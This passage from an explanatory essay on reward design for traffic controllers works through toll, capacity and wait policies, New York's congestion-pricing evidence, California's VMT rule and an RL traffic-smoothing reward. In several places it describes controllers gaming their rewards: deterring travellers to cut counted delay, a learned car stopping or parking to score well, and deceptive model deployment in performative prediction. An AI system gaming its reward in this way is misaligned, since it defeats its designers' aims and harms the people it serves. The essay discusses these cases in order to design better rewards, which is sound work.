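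Suppose the data in the one-road example record whether each of the 5,000 current travelers makes the trip. If the controller can impose a wait of up to 10 minutes, it can deter 1,000 of them, so its power is 0.2. With a four-minute cap, like Minnesota's, it can deter only 400, so its power falls to 0.08. The cap also lowers the most it can take off the counted time from 5 minutes to 2.

In Hardt and colleagues' model of firms and customers, competition and outside options reduce performative power. Two firms that offer identical services may have none, while a monopoly that can treat each person differently has the most. But a road controller rewarded for low delay is not penalized when people leave. For the more responsive population in the one-road example, whose limit is 37 − 0.4Q minutes, a 10-minute wait deters 37 percent of travelers and cuts the counted time to 25.7 minutes. Good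 alternatives protect these travelers from serious harm, but also make it easier for the controller to improve its reward by deterring people.

A controller that also runs the road signs could deter people without making anyone wait. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) proves that an institution can do better by showing people one model and using another. An airline, for example, might advertise one price on search sites and charge another when customers book. The paper also finds that users remain unprotected when institutions voluntarily include a penalty for deception in their calculations. In the one-road example, signs that announced a nonexistent 10-minute wait would keep 1,000 people at home for as long as drivers believed them. A rule that posted times must match measured ones would prevent this,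 but a four-minute cap on waiting would not.

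## Choosing a reward for people who adapt

Capping waits or requiring accurate signs prevents particular abuses, but the controller's reward may still improve when people stay home. A more direct remedy is to count every deterred trip as a loss. Traveler surplus does this because it includes what each trip is worth to the person making it.

### Four policies for one road

The one-road example starts with 5,000 trips an hour, each taking 35 minutes. The table compares leaving the road alone with three policies. The city can retime the signals so that R rises from 4 to 5, hold everyone at the entrance for 10 minutes that the controller doesn't count, or charge a toll that people dislike as much as 16.7 minutes of travel. The figures describe one hour of traffic after people have responded, for the population whose limit is 60 − 5Q minutes.

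| | No change | More capacity | Uncounted wait | Toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips (thousands) | 5 | 5.56 | 4 | 3.33 |
| Minutes per trip on the road | 35 | 32.2 | 30 | 26.7 |
| Total time on the road (thousand minutes) | 175 | 179 | 120 | 88.9 |
| Traveler surplus (thousand minutes) | 62.5 | 77.2 | 40 | 27.8 |
| Toll revenue (thousand minutes) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55.6 |
| Surplus plus revenue (thousand minutes) | 62.5 | 77.2 | 40 | 83.3 |

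A controller that minimized time on the road, whether average or total, would rank the toll first, the wait second and the extra capacity last. The toll would beat the wait only because it deters more people. A controller that maximized traveler surplus without counting revenue would rank the extra capacity first, the pointless wait second and the toll last. If revenue counted too, the toll would come first, the extra capacity second and the wait last.

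With no change, the most eager traveler would accept a 60-minute trip but spends only 35 minutes, a surplus of 25 minutes. The least eager traveler has no surplus. The average surplus is 12.5 minutes per trip, or 62,500 minutes over 5,000 trips.

No city knows each person's limit, but it can estimate a change in surplus from trip counts and the burden of a trip:

change in surplus = ½ × (trips before + trips after) × (burden before − burden after).

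As before, people who start or stop traveling count for half the change. For the wait, the formula gives ½ × (5 + 4) × (35 − 40), or a loss of 22.5 thousand minutes. If the designer left the wait out of the burden, it would give a *gain* of 22.5 thousand. Surplus therefore protects travelers only if the burden includes everything they bear. The change in trip counts must also be caused by the policy and not, say, a recession.

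A controller rewarded for surplus, unlike one with a path-specific objective, can account for people's decisions about whether to travel, because discouraging someone from traveling lowers its reward unless others gain more.

### Where the toll comes from

When Q thousand people travel, each trip takes 10 + 5Q minutes. One more traveler lengthens everyone else's trip by 0.005 minutes, or 5Q minutes in total. That traveler considers only their own 10 + 5Q minutes, but their trip adds 10 + 10Q minutes to everyone's combined travel time.

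With 5,000 trips, the last person to join gains nothing and costs the others 25 minutes. Trips are worth their full cost only up to the point where

60 − 5Q = 10 + 10Q,

which gives Q = 3.33. At that volume, each trip delays others by 5 × 3.33 = 16.7 minutes in total. A toll of that size makes each driver take the delay into account. Economists call it a Pigouvian toll, after the same Arthur Pigou who described the two roads.

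A designer who calculated the toll from current traffic would set it too high, at 25 minutes. Only 2,500 people would travel, and surplus plus revenue would be 78.1 thousand minutes instead of 83.3. If the city kept resetting the toll to match the delay it observed, the toll would go from 25 to 12.5, 18.8, 15.6 and so on toward 16.7. Retraining works here, unlike in the green-time example, because the toll formula already includes the harm that each extra trip does to others. With the more responsive population, whose limit is 37 − 0.4Q, the swings would shrink by only about 7 percent each time, so the city would do better to move the toll only part of the way to each new value.

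### What surplus leaves out

The toll's advantage depends heavily on how the city uses the revenue. Each driver who keeps traveling pays the equivalent of 16.7 minutes and saves 8.3, so before the city spends the revenue, nobody on this road is better off. If the city divided the revenue equally among the original 5,000 travelers, each would receive the equivalent of 11.1 minutes and everyone would be better off, including those who gave up the trip. The refund must not depend on whether a person drives, or it would cancel the toll.

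If the city wastes enough of the money, the ranking changes. The toll beats doing nothing only if people get at least 62.5 percent of the revenue back in value, and it beats the extra capacity only if they get at least 89 percent. A reward that adds revenue to surplus assumes they get back 100 percent.

Converting money into minutes also hides differences in income. At $30 an hour, a toll of $8.33 counts as 16.7 minutes. For someone who would pay only $10 to save an hour, the same toll is as unwelcome as 50 minutes in traffic. For someone who would pay $60, it is equivalent to 8.3 minutes, about what the faster road saves. The toll therefore removes trips by people with less money as well as trips of little importance. A cleaner on a night shift with no bus may count the same in the calculation as a shopper who could easily go tomorrow. A designer can give more weight to poorer travelers'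 losses, but someone has to decide how much more.

Surplus also omits people who aren't traveling, such as those who breathe the exhaust. This is easier to correct if someone can put a value on the harm. If each trip harmed bystanders by the equivalent of 5 minutes, the best toll would rise from 16.7 minutes to 20, and 3,000 people an hour would travel.

### New York's congestion charge

On January 5, 2025, New York began charging most cars $9 a day to enter Manhattan at or below 60th Street between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays and between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekends. The charge is 75 percent lower at night. Two highways along the edges of Manhattan are exempt, taxi and ride-hailing passengers pay a small fee per trip, and low-income residents pay half after their first ten trips in a month. The toll wasn't calculated to match the harm each driver does to others, as a Pigouvian toll would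 be. The transit authority had approved $15, but the governor paused the plan in June 2024, and it later returned at $9.

#### What to compare New York with

The toll began everywhere in the zone at once and may affect roads far outside the zone. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) notes that this leaves no obvious control group within the city. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (2026), Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, used Google Maps data on other large American cities to construct a *synthetic control*, an estimate of how fast New York's traffic would have moved without the toll.

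They estimate that the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11 percent. The gain was 15 percent in the first four months and 10 percent after that, which they consider consistent with drivers returning as they learned the streets were faster. Induced demand would produce this pattern, but returning drivers must pay $9 a day, so more of the gain in speed can last than on an untolled road.

An earlier version of the study, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), covered only the first two months of the toll. The estimates changed considerably as more data came in:

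| Increase in speed due to the toll | Estimate from the first two months | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Roads in the zone | 15% | 11% |
| Outside roads on which at least 80% of drivers also use the zone | 16% | 6.4% |
| Trips into the zone | 8% | 3.7% |
| Trips within the zone | 8% | 4% |
| Trips out of the zone | 3% | 6.2% |
| Trips entirely outside the zone | 1% | 0.4–1.9% |

The early version also found that traffic in the Bronx had slowed by 2.5 percent, which supported fears that drivers would detour around Manhattan. The later paper finds little evidence of slowdowns anywhere. Outside the zone, traffic sped up more on roads where a larger share of drivers had been heading into it, so the main effect seems to have been fewer trips rather than longer detours.

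#### Fewer cars, by different counts

*Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) reports that 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the toll's first year, a drop of 11 percent. Prajapati (2026), in *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes*, compared sampled streets in the zone with Manhattan streets just north of it and estimated a much larger effect, a 42 percent cut in traffic.

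If drivers moved to the northern streets to avoid the toll, that comparison would exaggerate the fall. But this can't be the whole explanation, because if traffic in the zone fell by 11 percent, traffic on the northern streets would have had to rise by about 53 percent to produce Prajapati's estimate. His sample of streets may be unrepresentative, or the counts may measure something different from entries. He also finds 25 percent more traffic on the East River bridges and attributes it to drivers switching routes, but that estimate is a before-and-after comparison without a control group.

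*Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* covers a narrower area, comparing changes just inside the 60th Street boundary with changes just outside it. Passenger traffic near the boundary fell by about 21 percent and ambulance travel times fell by 63 to 70 seconds, with little sign that traffic moved to the area just outside. The 21 percent fall is compatible with the 11 percent fall for the whole zone, because people going somewhere near the edge can avoid the toll most easily.

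Few people seem to have changed when they traveled. Pandit (2025), in *Behavioral Responses to Time-Varying Congestion Pricing*, used data on visits to businesses and found a 5.75 percent shift, but only around 5 a.m. on weekdays, when the daytime toll begins. Such data probably miss many commuters, but most people also have little opportunity to avoid a 16-hour toll period by leaving earlier.

SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that by October 2026 entries were below even their first-year level. Yet the city's indicator of taxi speeds had fallen, while the state's before-and-after figures showed faster traffic. These results are consistent with Cook and colleagues' finding, because speeds can fall for other reasons, as they did after adaptive signals arrived in Midtown, and still be higher than they would have been without the toll. But a city that retrained its controller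 on the taxi indicator alone could mistakenly conclude that the toll had failed.

#### Who gained

Most of the benefit went to people who never paid. Draft slides by Cook's team, *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, give figures for an average day, valuing drivers' time at $40 an hour:

| | Trips that paid | Trips that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Private car trips | 274,000 | 27.3 million |
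| Time saved | 12,780 hours | 89,930 hours |
| Average toll | $7.90 | – |
| Gain to drivers before the city uses the revenue | −$1.7 million | +$3.6 million |

A paying driver saved about 2.8 minutes and would have to value time at $169 an hour to break even. Other drivers saved only about 12 seconds each (about eight seconds a trip in later results reported by Gizmodo), but there were a hundred times as many of them. A reward that counted only priced trips would therefore show a loss, while one that counted the whole region would show a gain, much as the evaluation of the same signals in Cottbus depended on whether it covered the inner city or the wider network.

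The slides use trips made after the toll began, so they leave out what people lost by giving up a trip. That loss is probably modest. If private car entries also fell by 11 percent, drivers gave up about 34,000 trips a day. At $40 an hour, each lost at most about $6, since anyone who valued the trip more than that would have paid, and the total is at most $0.2 million a day. A larger uncertainty is whether savings of eight or twelve seconds are worth a proportional share of $40, since many drivers wouldn't notice them.

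The tolls raised $562 million in the first year, according to TTNews' *Federal Judge Backs MTA in New York Congestion Toll Case*, and the city's transit authority expects them to finance $15 billion of improvements. Whether paying drivers eventually gain more than they lose depends partly on how well the authority spends the money.

The evidence on shops and air is less clear. Cook and colleagues found little effect on spending, visits or fine particles. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* found a significant fall in spending with one comparison method but no significant change with another, and warns that ignoring effects on the control areas can reverse a study's conclusion. *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds* (Warren, 2026) describes a city health department report that found stable or slightly better air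 quality, with no increase in pollution near highways outside the zone. But *Congestion pricing is working in New York City* (Harvey, 2025) describes a study that found lower pollution across the metropolitan area. Pollution was already falling in the city, so each study's result depends on what it assumes would have happened without the toll.

#### In court, and in Stockholm

The Trump administration tried to end the program in February 2025. On March 3, 2026, a federal judge ruled that it had acted unlawfully but did not bar future attempts (6sqft, *Congestion pricing lives on*, 2026). The government appealed in June. In its latest brief, it argues that an agency can reconsider an approval it has given (Colon, *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*, 2026). In July, an appeals court refused to pause the toll at the request of two suburban counties (Uebelacker, *Second Circuit rejects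 last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*, 2026). But on November 18, the administration offered cities $100 million in grants that they can use for congestion pricing, among other things (Nessen, *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*, 2026).

The dispute may affect the measurements, because someone who expects a court to end the toll has little reason to sell a car or move closer to a subway station. The slow responses may therefore have barely begun. New York also plans to raise the toll to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031, which will make it harder to distinguish a delayed response to the first toll from a quick response to the next.

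Stockholm's toll has a longer record. Prajapati cites a 2014 study by Jonas Eliasson, which found that traffic fell by about 20 percent during a trial in 2006 and stayed lower after the toll became permanent. This suggests that people don't simply get used to paying and drive as before. New York's effect may not last as well, since the two cities have different tolls and different alternatives to driving. The early version of Cook and colleagues' paper reports that support for Stockholm's toll rose from 36 percent before it began to 66 percent a year later. People may therefore change their minds about a policy once they have lived with it, which complicates any reward based on their approval.

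### California's change from delay to miles

California changed by law how public agencies measure a project's effects on traffic. State law requires agencies to study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. For decades, most agencies judged effects on traffic by *level of service*, which grades a road or junction from A to F according to how freely cars move. A junction with signals gets an F if the average driver waits more than 80 seconds. In 2013, the legislature passed Senate Bill 743 (SB 743), which required the state to find a measure that would encourage lower greenhouse gas emissions, more ways to travel and a mix of land uses. The state chose *vehicle miles traveled* (VMT), and the change took effect statewide in July 2020.

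The old measure had favored building in places that were worse for the climate. Suppose a developer can put the same homes downtown or at the edge of the city, and the residents will make 100 car trips a day in either place. The downtown trips average 3 miles but pass through a crowded junction, while the trips from the edge average 15 miles on empty roads. The downtown homes add more delay at nearby junctions, so they score worse on the old measure, but their VMT is 300 miles a day instead of 1,500.

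When a junction got a bad grade, a developer or city would usually widen it, which made matters worse by attracting more driving. A bus or bicycle lane that slowed cars could also count as harm to the environment, even if it reduced pollution.

SB 743 changed which projects face an obstacle. State guidance from 2018 lets agencies presume that most homes close to good transit are acceptable, and it suggests that residents of homes elsewhere should drive at least 15 percent less per person than the existing average. Highway agencies must now estimate the extra driving a wider road will attract and consider how to offset it. It is hard to say how much driving the law has prevented, because the pandemic disrupted travel a few months before the deadline.

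Builders object that offsetting VMT raises home prices, especially in outlying areas where land is cheap. Rural officials object that their residents have few alternatives to driving. Another objection is that VMT leaves out delay, which matters to the people stuck in traffic. Cities can still study delay for their own planning, but under SB 743 car delay alone no longer counts as an environmental harm.

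#### How the new measure can mislead

VMT is a reasonable rough measure of pollution, but it would be a bad reward for a traffic controller. In the one-road example, every trip covers the same distance, so fewer trips mean fewer miles. Better signals increase VMT by 11 percent, while the pointless wait cuts it by 20 percent. A controller that minimized VMT would choose the wait, and it would score best if nobody traveled. VMT also counts a drive to a hospital the same as any other drive of the same length, and a mile in an electric car the same as a mile in a diesel truck.

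People can game it, too. A developer may split a large project into several small ones, because the 2018 guidance lets agencies skip the analysis for projects that generate fewer than 110 trips a day. An agency that wants to widen a highway can choose the forecasting model that predicts the least extra driving. Manville found a tenfold gap between forecasts in Southern California, so the choice of model can greatly change the estimate.

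Offsets raise the same problem as paying paper mills to use less electricity. If a highway agency pays for a bus service to offset extra driving, someone has to estimate how much people would have driven without the bus. The agency benefits from a high estimate, and nobody can observe the true figure.

In June 2025, Assembly Bill 130 exempted many housing projects in existing urban areas from environmental review, so neither delay nor VMT is now an obstacle for them. The law also lets developers of other projects offset their VMT by paying into a state fund for affordable housing near transit, and it required the state to issue guidance on this by July 2026. This makes offsets simpler, but the amount of driving each dollar prevents is still an estimate. The VMT estimate for a given road project could also change if the state revises its highway elasticities.

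### Limits the controller can't trade away

Surplus, delay and VMT are all totals, so small gains for many people can hide a large loss for a few. Suppose new ramp meters save 990 drivers one minute each and make 10 others wait an hour. Total delay falls by 390 minutes, so a controller that minimized it would allow this. A controller with a four-minute cap on waits, like the Twin Cities', could not.

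A designer could heavily penalize long waits instead of capping them. The controller might still impose long waits whenever the benefit to the freeway outweighed the penalty, and the designer would have to guess how large the penalty should be. A cap is easier to explain to someone stuck on the ramp. It reduces efficiency somewhat, as Minnesota's slower freeways suggest, and it must be defined carefully. If waits are timed only from a detector on the ramp, a controller can satisfy the cap while the queue stretches back onto a city street.

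#### Gaps in front of a hundred cars

Limits also shaped a reward for cars that smooth out traffic. On busy highways, small changes in speed grow into waves of braking and accelerating, which waste fuel. A car that leaves a larger gap can absorb some of the braking ahead of it. In November 2022, researchers ran 100 Nissan Rogues with experimental cruise control on Interstate 24 near Nashville for five days (Vanderbilt University, *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*). *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) discusses the learned controllers used in the test, which it calls the largest of its kind as of 2023.

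Members of the team published a full reward for controllers trained for the same highway. The cars in the trial may have used a different version. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024), the controller loses points at each step for four things:

- 0.06 × the average fuel use of the car and the 24 vehicles behind it;
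- 0.02 × the square of its own acceleration;
- 0.6 if the gap to the car ahead is outside set limits;
- 0.005 × the gap in seconds.

Lichtlé and colleagues point out that with only the first two terms, a car could save energy and avoid accelerating by stopping or leaving an enormous gap. This resembles the simulated car that parked on an entrance ramp to keep average speed high. The last two terms discourage this. A three-second gap subtracts 0.015 points, while a gap outside the limits subtracts 40 times as much.

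Software outside the learned policy enforces the limits, so they are more than penalties. The car must speed up if the gap exceeds 120 meters or the distance it covers in six seconds, whichever is longer. It must brake if, by a deliberately cautious calculation, it could hit the car ahead within six seconds. The maximum gap matters because the penalty on time gaps switches off when the car is nearly stationary, so that penalty alone would not stop a controller from parking.

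A larger gap also invites other drivers to cut in. The researchers trained the controller in a single lane where nobody could, which is a version of the fixed-demand assumption. They then tested it with a model of lane changes based on data from Interstate 24. The table shows how much farther all the traffic went on a gallon when 4 percent of vehicles used the controller:

| Recorded traffic pattern | Nobody cuts in | Drivers change lanes |
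|---|---|---|
| 1 (mostly free-flowing) | +4.3% | +6.1% |
| 2 | +7.0% | +9.4% |
| 3 | +9.0% | +7.2% |
| 4 | +9.2% | +8.5% |
| 5 | +17.1% | +8.4% |
| 6 (many stop-and-go waves) | +20.0% | +15.4% |

Lane changes removed about half the benefit in the fifth pattern and a quarter in the sixth, but increased it in the two patterns with the smallest gains. On average, about four-fifths of the benefit remained, so lane changes reduced the predicted gain without reversing it, at least in simulation.

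Drivers who cut in to fill the gaps did let more vehicles through. Even so, the controller reduced throughput by 5 percent in the sixth pattern. Its reward doesn't include throughput, so the upper gap limit accounts for it indirectly. Lichtlé and colleagues found that a higher limit saved more energy but usually let fewer vehicles through. Whoever sets the limit, here 120, has to decide how much road space a gallon of fuel is worth.

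### A procedure for writing the reward

The designer can begin by listing how people might respond and how soon, from route changes within days to house moves over years. The list should include false signals to the controller, drivers who cut in, and who bears each effect, including people who don't travel. There is good evidence for most of these responses individually, but nobody has shown that writing such a list produces better controllers. Still, it takes little effort and could have helped Minnesota's engineers.

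Next, the designer should score each candidate policy after people have responded, under several assumptions about how strongly they respond. The table below gives the change in surplus plus revenue for the one-road example, in hours per hour of traffic, excluding the costs of the signals and of toll collection. The last column combines the better signals with a toll equivalent to 15 minutes.

| How people respond | More capacity | Uncounted wait | Toll of 16.7 minutes | Capacity and toll |
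|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips stay at 5,000 | +417 | −833 | 0 | +417 |
| Limit of 60 − 5Q | +244 | −375 | +347 | +561 |
| Limit of 37 − 0.4Q | +42 | −50 | +460 | +623 |

The wait does harm in every row, so the designer can reject it without knowing the elasticity. Choosing between capacity and the toll is harder. If each costs the equivalent of 100 hours, capacity isn't worth it for the most responsive population, and the toll isn't worth it if nobody responds, because it then only moves money. The combination is worth 200 hours in every row. A designer who is unsure of the response should prefer a policy that works well across the plausible range, like this one, to one that is slightly better under a single guess.

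British road planners already calculate results with variable demand, so that part of the procedure is practical. The theory behind it is strong, and the simulations of Cottbus and Weetwood show that rerouting can change which signals look best. The advice to choose policies that hold up across several elasticities has less support. It follows from the arithmetic, but field trials haven't compared controllers chosen this way with controllers chosen from a single forecast. A designer who tries three elasticities that are all too low will also be confident in a wrong answer, so the range has to include the true value.

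Before switching the controller on, the city should set aside places that will keep the old policy. This step has the best evidence of all. The Twin Cities shutdown had no comparison region, which weakened its results. In New York, Cook and colleagues used other cities to separate the toll's effect from a general rise in speeds that winter. Traffic in the zone sped up from 8.2 to 9.7 miles an hour, or 18 percent, and they attributed 15 percentage points of that to the toll. Untreated areas must be far enough away that the policy doesn't affect them, which rules out neighboring streets. Alternating treated and untreated days avoids the need for a second city but misses slow responses.

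The city should count trips as well as delay, and include every wait, toll and detour in the burden of a trip. Otherwise it can't tell whether traffic sped up because the road works better or because fewer people use it. In New York, toll-gate counts and speeds on surrounding roads together gave a much fuller picture than either would have alone. Trip counts don't measure what the missing trips were worth, so it is useful to also survey people who stopped traveling, particularly those with low incomes or no good alternative.

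Finally, the city should decide in advance when it will review the reward, as well as the controller's score. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a public document that records what a reward counts and why, with a log of every change. Its example is an imaginary deployment of cars that smooth traffic near a freeway exit. Over several versions, the operators extend the planning horizon, respond to complaints and add measures they had not thought to monitor. The imaginary example is plausible, but it isn't evidence that such reports prevent harm.

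The evidence on when to hold the review is stronger. New York's estimated speed gain fell from 15 to 10 percent after four months, and the response to new road capacity takes three to ten years. A review after one year would catch changes of route and many changes in the number of trips. The city should schedule another after about five years and not extend the treatment to the untreated areas until then.
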